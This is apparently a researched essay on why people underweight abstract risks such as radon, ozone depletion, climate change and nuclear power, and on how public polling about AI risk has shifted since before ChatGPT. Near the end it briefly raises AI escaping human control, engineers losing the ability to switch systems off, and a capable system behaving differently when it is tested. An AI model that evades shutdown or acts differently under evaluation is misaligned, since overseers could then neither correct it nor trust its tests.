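People tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about a risk from a record of this kind, and too much when somebody tells them the odds. This difference is called the description-experience gap. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) demonstrated it with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read descriptions of gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, clicked each as often as they liked to see what it paid, and then chose one to play for money.

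One problem, which resembles the choice between paying for safety and hoping for the best, offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had clicked the buttons. Across all six problems, the average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points. The stakes were only two cents a point, but Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* describes systematic discrepancies of the same kind across a dozen years of research.

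Much of the gap arises because people stop sampling early. The students typically clicked each button about seven times, and an event with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven tries almost half the time. As a result, 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied, and many never saw it. It seems harsh to call this a failure of judgement, since nobody can properly weigh an outcome they don't know exists. Klingebiel and Zhu likewise argue that the gap depends partly on what information people receive, because a handful of observations justifies less confidence than a stated probability does.

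Experts face the same problem in their own work. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A parent reads that number, while a doctor remembers many vaccinated children and probably no seizures. Hertwig and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why doctors and parents disagree, but did not test it on either group. An engineer who has run thousands of AI systems without a disaster could be in the same position as the doctor.

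Telling people the odds may help only briefly. In later experiments, people who knew the odds chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to take the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they came to prefer the gamble. Similarly, people who hear a warning might become more willing to accept the risk after several quiet years. Stating the risk over a longer period could help, since a 1% yearly chance is also an 18% chance over 20 years.

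### The number of victims

Scope insensitivity is the failure of concern to grow with the size of a harm. The standard example is a survey published in 1993 by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues, which asked roughly 1,200 shoppers in Atlanta what their households would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in waste-oil ponds. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. The average offer was only a tenth higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000.

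This famous example is weaker evidence than it seems. Exxon, which was facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* spill, sponsored the research and stood to gain if surveys of this kind looked unreliable. Respondents also read that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so all three numbers may have sounded small. The economist Richard Carson reviewed the wider literature in 1997 and found that people in most such surveys offered to pay more for larger benefits.

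The problem is milder when human lives are at stake. In a study published in 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked students how many lives a medical institute must save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the target disease killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 when it killed 290,000. The students seem to have judged the grant partly by the share of victims it would save, so each life counted for less when more people were dying.

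People judge numbers more easily when they can compare them. The psychologist Christopher Hsee has shown that people also respond more to a quantity when they see it next to another one. Each Atlanta shopper saw only one number and had no way of knowing whether 2,000 birds was a lot. Respondents to a poll that covers only human extinction likewise have nothing to compare it with.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a set of studies with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants considered a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and everyone dead. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued, using a similar example, that the second difference is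 much greater, because extinction also prevents every future generation. In the basic version of the question, only about 23% of participants chose the second difference.

This is not plainly an error, because with eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second 1.6 billion, so someone who counts only the living is right to find the first step worse. Parfit's answer depends on how much future people matter, which philosophers still dispute. But more participants judged the second step worse when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences, and most did when told that the survivors would otherwise build a very good future. Many had apparently not thought about the future until prompted.

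Schubert and colleagues also questioned people committed to reducing existential risk, and a large majority judged extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. This group is a poor test of whether expertise corrects the judgement, since many of them probably took up the cause because they already held that view.

### Remote events

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people picture distant events in general terms and near ones in detail. In their construal level theory, an event is psychologically distant if it is far off in time or space, happens to other people, or is unlikely. In a typical experiment, participants imagine doing something either tomorrow or in a year, then choose between two descriptions of it. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house".

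A 2015 meta-analysis of 267 experiments, by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues, found that distance made people's descriptions more abstract by about half a standard deviation. That figure is probably too high, because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. In 2021 Abigail Sánchez and colleagues published a large test of the effect of time, with the analysis fixed in advance, and found an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, someone imagining next year will give a more abstract answer than someone imagining tomorrow about 58% of the time. The effect appears real but is much too small to explain why whole populations ignore a danger.

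Campaigners usually also need it to be true that people care less about what they picture abstractly, and the evidence for that is weaker. Climate change was the natural test because communicators had advised one another for years to make it feel local and immediate. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed the results in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) and concluded that many people already see climate change as near, and that experiments that make it seem closer generally don't lead people to do more about it.

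These studies relied mostly on students and members of the public, so they show little about whether experts are less affected. Experts who think about a danger every day might picture it in more detail, but they also work with statistics and models, which represent the future very abstractly.

### What researchers have tested on AI

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that exponential growth bias prevents people from appreciating how quickly AI might advance once it begins to improve itself. They say this makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid progress, feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss. Their argument is by analogy, since they did not measure the bias on any question about AI. A reader might also calculate the growth correctly and still dismiss *AI 2027* because they doubt that AI will speed up its own development by that much. A researcher could separate these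 two explanations by telling people to assume a doubling time for some AI capability and asking when it will reach a given level. Answers that are still far too late would point to the arithmetical mistake, since the question already supplies the growth rate.

The research on rare events is also an analogy, and a looser one. The students in the gambling experiments could click a button again and see the bad outcome, whereas nobody can sample AI catastrophes. People know about such catastrophes only from descriptions, which led participants in the experiments to give rare events too much weight. But people learn about ordinary AI by using it, which could lead them to give catastrophes too little weight. The experiments do not show which influence is stronger.

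Studies of scale have covered human extinction itself, but Schubert and colleagues left AI out of their basic comparison. The German survey that asked people to rate AI destroying humanity did not ask them to compare it with a disaster that leaves survivors. The theory about distance fits the poor result for extinction in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, but the themes in that test also differed in how believable they were and in whether a voter could imagine a remedy.

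## What do earlier invisible risks show?

Psychology experiments usually last minutes and mostly use made-up hazards. But the public has lived with some real abstract risks for decades, and researchers have recorded what people understood about them, what changed their minds and how soon the change wore off. Radon and ozone depletion became public issues without any disaster. Climate change has been accompanied by years of news and extreme weather, and nuclear power has had three famous accidents.

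### Radon in the home

Radon is a radioactive gas that worried the US government's experts much more than it worried the public. It comes from uranium in the soil under houses. Nobody can see or smell it, and long exposure can cause lung cancer. In the 1990s American authorities estimated that it caused 7,000 to 30,000 deaths a year and that about 6% of homes were above the recommended limit. Unlike most abstract risks, radon is easy to check, because a homeowner can buy a cheap kit, leave it in the house and send it to a laboratory.

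In *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process* (1992), the psychologist Neil Weinstein and the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman used seven sets of data from New Jersey to study how people responded to radon. In 1986, half of the homeowners surveyed in the affected region had never thought about testing. Less than three years later, that share had fallen to 14% in roughly the same region. Testing rose more slowly. In 1986, 6.6% had finished or started a test, compared with 22% in a later statewide sample that deliberately included extra people from the high-risk area. In a survey confined to that area, a third had done so. Residents did not ignore radon altogether, but most who had heard about it did nothing.

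Personal warnings did not make homeowners more likely to order a test. In one experiment, 647 homeowners who had not tested received an order form for a $23 test kit. Half also got a phone call and a personal letter warning that their home was in a high-risk area. The others got only a thank-you and a promise of general information. Fifteen per cent ordered a kit, with no difference between the groups.

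Weinstein and Sandman's explanation is that people respond to a hazard in stages. They hear of it, start to think it concerns them, decide what to do, and do it. Information that helps at one stage may be useless at the next. Weinstein, Sandman and colleagues (1998) tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* with 1,897 homeowners in Columbus, Ohio, where about 70% of homes had high radon levels. Everyone watched a six-minute video about radon. The researchers kept those who were then undecided about testing or had decided to test, and randomly gave them a video about the local risk, a video on how to test with an order form for a $7 kit, both, or nothing more. Interviewers phoned nine or ten weeks later to find out who had ordered a test.

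| Before the second video | Nothing more | Risk video | How-to video and form | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Had decided to test | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

The risk video sharply raised people's estimates of the risk, and 42% of the undecided people who saw it at least decided to test, compared with 19% of those who got nothing more. But on its own, the video produced no clear increase in orders. The instructions and the form quadrupled orders among people who had already decided to test.

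Participants also discounted what they heard. After hearing in the video that 73% of local homes had high levels, they put the chance for their own home at 54% on average. They raised their estimates more for their neighbours' homes than for their own. They could not all have had good reason to expect less radon than their neighbours, although someone with an unusually airy house might.

These results probably overstate the videos' effect. The participants were volunteers, 77% of them had finished college, and the researchers had excluded anyone who had already decided against testing. The experiment also ended too soon to show how long the concern lasted. But when Weinstein and colleagues interviewed Columbus residents before the experiment, eight years after the last local campaign, they found little more than vague memories of old news stories. *Factors Associated with Residential Radon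 Testing Intentions* (2009) reports that only 8 to 15% of people had tested or considered testing, and *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model* (2023) reports that few Canadians act either.

Part of the reason is surely that radon is natural, so it arouses little dread or anger. Sandman calls it a "high-hazard low-outrage" risk. Bostrom adds that lay people tend to underestimate how risk accumulates over repeated small exposures, and a lifetime in a house with radon involves many of them. The Columbus results also suggest a more ordinary reason, since many people accepted that they were at risk but never got around to ordering the kit. Inaction is therefore poor evidence that people have failed to grasp a danger.

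### Ozone: a hole in the shield

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift high into the atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which filters out ultraviolet light from the sun. Scientists had already estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

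Nobody had yet observed the ozone loss, and the industry campaigned to discredit the theory. Even so, American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of the remaining sprays. Millions of people had changed what they bought because an invisible gas was said to be destroying an invisible layer, which would give people cancer years later. This counts against the complacency view, on which people relax until a catastrophe happens.

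The sociologist Sheldon Ungar has the best-known explanation of why the ozone problem produced some public understanding and concern when climate change did not. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, Ungar (2000) assumes that most people know very little science and attributes the difference to "bridging metaphors", which connect a scientific claim to something people already know from popular culture. In the main example, given by Vice, news stories described the ozone layer as a shield, much like the one around the starship *Enterprise* in *Star Trek*, and viewers knew what happens to a ship when its shields fail.

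The ozone hole metaphor works because it shows how the harm happens. A shield keeps rays out, a hole lets them in, and the rays burn whoever is underneath. Someone who knows nothing about chlorine can still work out why the damage matters and why it would help to stop making the hole bigger. Climate change had only the greenhouse metaphor, which doesn't suggest danger or explain what coal has to do with it.

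A good deal of evidence counts against Ungar's argument, or at least against its stronger versions. Scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985, so it cannot explain why people stopped buying aerosol sprays in the 1970s. The image of an ozone shield could explain it, but Europeans had the same science and the same image, and Sunstein reports that the public in most European countries was fairly indifferent. Metaphors may also help understanding less than they seem to. In an experiment with 510 people, some metaphors for environmental ideas, including the greenhouse effect, made readers feel they understood slightly better but did not improve their actual comprehension.

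In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, the political scientist Roger Pielke doubts that the public was very worried about ozone depletion. He cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88, just after governments had agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. Ozone depletion ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and fewer than half of Americans were seriously concerned about it. The poll is strong evidence against the idea that public alarm forced the treaty through. It is weaker evidence against Ungar, because people can understand a problem without ranking it highly, and Pielke doesn't report where climate change ranked in the same poll.

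The more serious difficulty is that protecting the ozone layer was much cheaper than cutting greenhouse gases. Sunstein thinks consumers acted partly because skin cancer is easy to picture and partly because giving up spray cans was no real hardship. Governments had similar incentives. White House economists calculated that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, and the chemical company DuPont saw a market for substitutes. Because ozone had both the better metaphor and the cheaper remedy, comparing it with climate change can't show which mattered more. The radon experiments suggest that the cheap remedy was more important than Ungar thinks.

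It also helped that the theory was right. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat might be smaller than scientists had thought, and some American negotiators said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known this in 1977. If scientists had learned nothing more, people might now cite the consumers of the 1970s as an example of a public that panics over speculation.

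### Climate change and the wrong picture

People remembered the ozone hole and began to use it to explain climate change. Meira, in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, reports that 59% of Spaniards agreed in 2000 that climate change is a consequence of the ozone hole, and that 71.1% agreed by 2013. The hole is not what heats the planet. CFCs do trap some heat, but they contribute much less to warming than carbon dioxide does. Meira argues that people make sense of a new problem using ideas they already have. The hole was already familiar, and it seemed obvious that a hole would let in more sun. Many Spaniards also thought that cancer was the main health threat from climate change.

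Bostrom, Daniel Read and several colleagues had found the same confusion in Pittsburgh in the early 1990s. They began with mental-models interviews, which draw out a person's own picture of what causes what. The interviewer starts with an open question, follows up only on what the person mentions, and saves specific prompts for the end. Researchers then compare the answers with an expert account. Most interviewees were worried about global warming, which they thought was bad and likely. But they often blamed spray cans or pollution in general, and some took "greenhouse effect" to mean hot, steamy air. They mostly proposed general pollution controls as remedies.

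In *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) turned the interviews into a questionnaire for two groups of well-educated people, who had little idea that carbon dioxide would be the main cause of any serious warming. According to Whitmarsh (2009), only 18% mentioned burning fossil fuels without a prompt. When Read, Reynolds and colleagues (2010) gave the same questionnaire to a similar group in 2009, people rarely named ozone depletion as a cause and were far more likely to name energy use. Educated Americans had largely corrected the mistake, but only after up to 17 years of heavy publicity.

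The Spanish and American trends seem to conflict, probably in part because the questions took different forms. The Spanish interviewers gave people the ozone explanation and asked whether they agreed, whereas the Pittsburgh respondents had to come up with causes themselves. Prompts can also make people look better informed. Whitmarsh notes that most people pick out the right causes of climate change from a list, but only 30% of Britons in one survey could name carbon dioxide as the main gas. A poll that asks whether people agree with a statement about how AI might cause harm would have the same problem.

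Some mistakes about how a risk works do more harm than others because they make waiting seem safe. Much of the carbon dioxide released into the atmosphere stays there for centuries, while ordinary air pollution mostly clears within days or weeks. Dryden and colleagues (2018) asked 119 people in Pennsylvania and 1,013 online how long each lasts, and people thought both last for decades. About a quarter of respondents believed that if climate change turned out to be serious, people could stop it when it happened. Waiting that long could work for smog, which clears quickly, but not for carbon dioxide. Confusing the ozone hole with the greenhouse effect does less harm, since someone who makes that mistake may still want to act now.

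People can still learn the mechanism of climate change. Sunlight warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases absorb some of it before it escapes to space. The psychologists Ranney and Clark found that almost no Americans could explain this, but that between 2 and 45 minutes of teaching produced a lasting improvement. The teaching also made liberals and conservatives more likely to accept that climate change is real. But acceptance fell when the researchers gave people misleading statistics instead.

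### Does extreme weather change people's minds?

Living through a flood or heatwave should make climate change less abstract, but it is only weakly linked to people's views of the risk. Across 302 estimates from 70 articles, the correlation between experiencing climate-related events and believing in or worrying about climate change averages about 0.10, which means that experience accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. The true figure could be smaller, because there are signs that studies with weak results went unpublished. In another pooled analysis, of 31 estimates, an extra degree of local warmth raised worry by 1.2%.

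Even these small effects may arise partly because beliefs shape what people say they have experienced. The correlation is higher when people report their own experience than when researchers use weather records, probably because someone who already believes in climate change is more likely to count a storm as an example of it. Marlon, writing for Yale Climate Communications, reports that 60% of Democrats say they have personally experienced global warming, compared with 22% of Republicans. They disagree even within the same county, where the weather is the same. The only weather that changed whether Americans believed they had experienced global warming was a run of hot, dry days.

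*The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs in Shaping Climate Change Perceptions*, a review of this research, reports that experience may lead to action only if people first attribute the event to climate change, and that those who firmly reject climate change may not make that connection even right after a disaster. Rare events also seem to have little influence unless they are recent. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, which pooled 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries, found that values, ideology and political allegiance predicted belief better than education did, and much better than experience of extreme weather did.

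The National Observer (2024) reports that 21% of conservative Republicans gave extreme weather as a leading reason for their views on climate change in 2024, up from 16% in 2017. Over the same years, the share who said that global warming isn't happening rose from 27% to 37%. Some of this change may have occurred because moderates stopped calling themselves conservative Republicans. Still, these figures give little sign that the weather is gradually persuading the group that global warming is happening.

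The same is true between countries. AlphaGalileo's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* describes a study in which nearly three-quarters of South Americans called climate change a very serious threat, compared with about half of Europeans. But people in countries with more exposure to hazards were not reliably more concerned, and those in some flood-prone regions worried relatively little. In the Niskanen Center's *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, the political scientist Sam Rowan also finds no sign that disasters lead to climate reforms at any level of government.

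### Three nuclear accidents

Reactor accidents are a better test than floods of what happens when an abstract danger suddenly becomes real, because a flood has many possible causes, while a reactor accident is clearly linked to nuclear power. Over more than three decades, CBS News asked Americans whether they approved of building more nuclear plants.

| When CBS asked | Approved of more plants |
|---|---|
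| 1977, before the accidents | 69% |
| April 1979, days after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | 57% |
| March 2011, days after Fukushima | 43% |

The drop after Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, was 23 points, although the accident released little radiation and killed nobody at the time. No storm has changed opinion about the climate nearly as much. Some of the drop may have happened before the accident, since the earlier poll was almost two years old. In 1994 the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap collected three decades of American polls and found that opposition overtook support in the early 1980s. Nuclear power was therefore already unpopular when Chernobyl made it more so, and that accident doesn't explain the whole gap between 46% and 34%. In 1988 the Dutch researchers Connie de Boer and Ineke Catsburg reviewed polls from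 several countries and found that opposition jumped after both accidents and then partly receded.

Polling was much more widespread by the time of the Fukushima accident in Japan. Within weeks of it, WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling firms, questioned about 34,000 people in 47 countries. Support for nuclear power had fallen from 57% to 49% on average, and from 62% to 39% in Japan. However, the "before" figures came from asking people what they had thought before the accident, and people often misremember their old opinions. Wouter Poortinga and colleagues compared surveys taken before and after the accident in Japan and Britain, and found that support collapsed in Japan while British attitudes hardly changed.

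In the United States the effect seems to have faded within a year. Gallup, using a different question from CBS, found 57% in favour of nuclear energy a few days before the accident and 57% again in March 2012. Support then fell to 44% by 2016 without any new accident, and rose to 61% by 2025. Gallup suggested that support fell because cheap fuel had made nuclear power seem less necessary. The 13-point decline was larger than the average worldwide drop after Fukushima, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing a change in opinion to the most dramatic event of the time.

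The change lasted much longer in Japan. Polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* first found a majority in favour of restarting the country's idle reactors in February 2023, nearly 12 years after the accident and during a surge in energy prices. Germany had no accident, but its parliament voted within months of Fukushima to close every German reactor. Public opinion had turned around by the time the last three shut down under that law in April 2023, when a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought closing them was a mistake.

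These polls measured approval and barely measured understanding. A person could turn against nuclear power after Fukushima because they learned that a reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down, or because they saw a building explode on television. The pollster would record the same answer in both cases.

### How quickly does experience fade?

Flood insurance is a cleaner measure of fading, because people have to pay to keep it and the yearly odds of a flood change little. In a 2014 study of American communities hit by large floods, the economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then declined steadily, with the increase gone within about nine years. It is hard to describe this as learning, because a family that needed insurance after the flood still needs it nine years later.

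Even the initial rise may overstate what people learned from the experience. Carolyn Kousky, another economist, found a similar rise after hurricanes, but it was gone within three years. She traced a large part of it to a rule that people who accept federal disaster aid must buy flood insurance. However, Gallagher found that insurance purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, so people there learned some of the lesson from local news.

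### What this means for AI

In all these cases, people could worry about a danger without understanding how it worked. Aerosol buyers did not need to know any chemistry, and the Pittsburgh interviewees were right that warming was a threat even though many were wrong about its cause. So a confused account of how AI might kill everyone doesn't show that the worry is unfounded. The confusion matters more when people choose a remedy. Someone who blames spray cans for global warming will support the wrong policy, and someone who expects army robots to turn hateful may want to ban military robots but see no reason to care how companies train other AI systems.

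The belief that people can wait may be the most dangerous of these mistakes. Waiting is reasonable for smog, and it is reasonable for AI if engineers can always switch a system off. According to the argument for existential risk, they may at some point lose that ability. Researchers would learn more about whether the public understands this argument by asking respondents if people could fix the problem after it appeared than by asking for a technical definition of AI.

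The cases also suggest that a short period of public concern can be enough if it leads to lasting measures. The American ban on aerosols and the closure of Germany's nuclear plants did not depend on people staying worried. Protection against radon depended much more on individual households, which had to remember the danger and order their own test kits, and most never did. AI is closer to nuclear power in this respect, since an individual who gives up chatbots does nothing to prevent a loss of control. Any effective remedy would have to come from companies or governments.

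AI risk is harder to measure than any of the earlier risks. Homeowners could test for radon, satellites could measure ozone, and anyone with a Geiger counter could check for fallout. These measurements did not end the political arguments, but they gave the public something to look at and, over time, showed who was right. No accepted instrument measures how close an AI system is to escaping human control. Tests of its behaviour are the nearest thing, but a capable system might behave differently when it is being tested.

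AI also changes faster than people's mental models of it. Educated Americans took up to 17 years to stop blaming the ozone hole for global warming, even though the physics didn't change. A picture of AI based on the first version of ChatGPT would have been out of date within a year or two. Smaller AI incidents might update that picture, as the reactor accidents did for nuclear power, but only if people see them as signs of a larger danger.

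## How have views of AI risk moved since before ChatGPT?

Few pollsters have asked similar samples the same question about AI year after year, which is what it takes to tell whether the public has become more worried. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys from North America and Europe, drawing on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. They found mixed evidence on whether attitudes to AI were becoming more positive or more negative, and called the lack of high-quality tracking studies a critical gap. Several survey series now run long enough to be useful, but they differ on when worry rose.

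### Before ChatGPT

The longest record tracks newspaper coverage rather than public opinion. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic about AI, and marked which hopes and fears it expressed.

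Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Specific fears changed more than the general tone. The share of AI articles expressing fear that humans would lose control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, and fear of job losses also rose sharply. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

The finding about loss of control comes from only 231 mentions in 30 years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if at least one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. But they applied the same rule to every year, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

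Treating the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion is harder to justify. Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise the fear of losing control of AI, ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit, and found a similar rise. But Reddit users were not typical of the public either, and many were probably discussing the same news. Attentive readers evidently came across the idea of losing control of AI more and more often in the years before ChatGPT, but we can't tell from this evidence how many of them believed it.

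In a survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, 41% supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. Just before answering, respondents read a definition of AI and five examples of its uses, such as blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer. Hardly any of the examples sounded alarming, so the results may overstate support.

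Zhang and Dafoe also asked about global risks, meaning events that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each respondent judged five risks from a list of 15. Of those asked about AI, 28% put the chance of harmful consequences within ten years at 60% or more. Over 60% of respondents gave a chance that high for cyber attacks, and likewise for natural disasters. About 35% expected the impact of AI's harms to be severe or catastrophic, compared with 69% for weapons of mass destruction. AI and synthetic biology ranked lowest for both likelihood and impact, with results too close to say which was lower.

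Americans saw AI as a risk, but they gave higher odds to almost every other risk they were asked about. More than a quarter considered an AI disaster on that scale more likely than not. Their ranking was a poor guide to what came next. Only 35% thought the massive spread of an infectious disease was at least 60% likely, and COVID-19 arrived soon afterwards.

People also had different technologies in mind when they thought of AI. When Zhang and Dafoe asked which technologies use AI, 64% picked robots that interact with people and 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36% picked Google Search and 29% Google Translate. Comparing their survey with polls from 2026 therefore partly means comparing opinions of technologies such as Siri with opinions of chatbots.

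### A jump in 2023

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the most useful American series. The series starts before ChatGPT and uses a probability sample, and Pew has asked almost the same question throughout. Respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

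In November 2021, 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, already twice the share who were more excited. The concerned share was 38% in December 2022 and 52% by early August 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Nearly all of the five-year rise happened in less than eight months. The December 2022 poll began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, so the release did not alarm people immediately.

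There was no AI catastrophe in those eight months, which is weak evidence against the complacency view. It is weak because the question is about daily life, so a respondent could have been thinking of homework rather than a catastrophe.

Pew changed the question once, in 2022. The 2021 version began with a short definition, which gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". From 2022, Pew dropped the definition and the word "programs". The new wording can't explain the jump, because the polls just before and after the jump both used it. It could have hidden a small change between 2021 and 2022, if opinion moved one way and the new wording pushed answers the other way.

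Most of the newly concerned seem to have previously felt equally concerned and excited. Between the 2022 and 2023 polls, the concerned share rose by 14 points, while the share who felt both equally fell by 10 and the excited share fell by 5. These changes could have occurred with few enthusiasts becoming pessimists, if many ambivalent people became somewhat more worried.

A poll's published margin of error applies to a single percentage in that poll. If two polls have margins of *a* and *b* points, the margin on the change between them is √(*a*² + *b*²). Pew's 2026 poll of 3,488 people had a margin of 1.8 points, so if the other polls were about as precise, a change has to exceed roughly 2.5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The 14-point jump is well above that threshold, but none of the yearly changes since 2023 exceeds it, including Pew's two-point rise between 2025 and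 2026.

### Extinction: a dip and a recovery

In April 2023, YouGov, a polling firm that uses opt-in panels, asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

Two earlier questions might have pushed people towards worry. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov polled another 1,000 people days later. It moved or removed those questions and asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. It also began by asking how likely AI was to end humanity, and the 10% who called this impossible were not asked how concerned they were. The total was again 46%.

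That is good evidence that the figure did not depend on the order of the questions. But in the second poll, before naming any causes, YouGov also asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. Anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about the end of the human race in general, so some people evidently became concerned only when the pollster named a specific cause. Naming AI as a cause probably raised the AI figure somewhat too.

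Since then the share has fallen and then risen. It was 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024, according to a YouGov figure reported by the trade publication MarketingProfs. In 2025 it rose from 37% in March to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and it was 45% in a poll run from 31 March to 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

The fall from 46% to 36% is too large for sampling error to explain. The rise between March and June 2025 barely exceeds the margin of error for the change, which was 5.7 points because each poll had a margin of about 4 points. The 8-point rise from March 2025 to spring 2026 is less likely to be chance. However, the last two points of that rise, after June 2025, could easily be chance, as could the one-point difference between April 2023 and spring 2026.

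Very few of these movements involved the most worried people. The share who were *very* concerned was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in 2026. People who say they are somewhat or not very concerned about extinction probably have no settled opinion on it and could easily switch between the two answers.

The polls also differ in format. Those of 3 April and 20 November 2023 were short polls of all adults, whereas those of 2025 and 2026 were long questionnaires about AI for adult citizens. In 2026 the question about extinction came after a long list of other worries, including deepfakes and surveillance. The change of format may explain some of the fall after 2023, although a list of worries would be more likely to raise concern than to lower it. The change does not affect the recovery since March 2025, because YouGov (2025) was already using the longer kind of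 questionnaire.

### More series from America, Australia and Britain

Gallup's polls for Bentley University, which ask a broader question of a randomly recruited panel, also show concern about AI falling and then rising again. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The 8-point rise since 2025 was largest among young adults and, with 3,270 people in the 2026 poll, is well beyond sampling error. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved for two years and then slipped from 31% to 27%, a drop closer to the margin of error.

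YouGov found an even steeper rise on a similar question. In December 2024, 34% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. That share rose to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. It was 46% by spring 2026, so the rise had stopped, at least for a while.

*As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports polls that Research!America, a health research advocacy group, commissioned from Zogby Analytics. Respondents choose between two statements: that AI has tremendous potential to improve their lives, or that it presents significant risks to their quality of life through lost jobs, lost privacy or abuse of data. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% to 49%, and the share choosing the benefits fell from about 52% to 43%.

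It is not clear when this rise began, because Research!America dates its first poll to the third quarter of 2020 in one chart and to August 2023 in a note to another. August falls in the third quarter, so either year could be the mistake. If the poll is from 2020, it is a rare reading from before ChatGPT, and the rise could have happened at the same time as the one Pew found. If it is from 2023, the rise came entirely after Pew's had finished. Research!America also says that people become more worried as they learn more about AI, but two trends rising together do not show that one causes the other.

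The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, asked people in Australia in 2024 and 2026 to weigh AI's potential benefits to society against its potential risks. The share who thought the risks were greater rose from 52% to 64% (*Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The 12-point rise would exceed sampling error even if each poll had questioned only 300 people. Neither poll offered a middle answer, and at least 97% of respondents picked a side each time.

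The only series here on human survival that began well before ChatGPT is British. YouGov (2023) had tracked for six years how many Britons see AI as a top threat to human survival, and found a sudden increase of 10 points in 2023. The American question about extinction began only in April 2023, and the British figures suggest that concern had already risen by then.

Even so, during the British government's AI Safety Summit in the autumn of 2023, only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* describes these figures as essentially the same as in its previous poll. So when people answer a general question about AI, most are probably thinking of something other than extinction.

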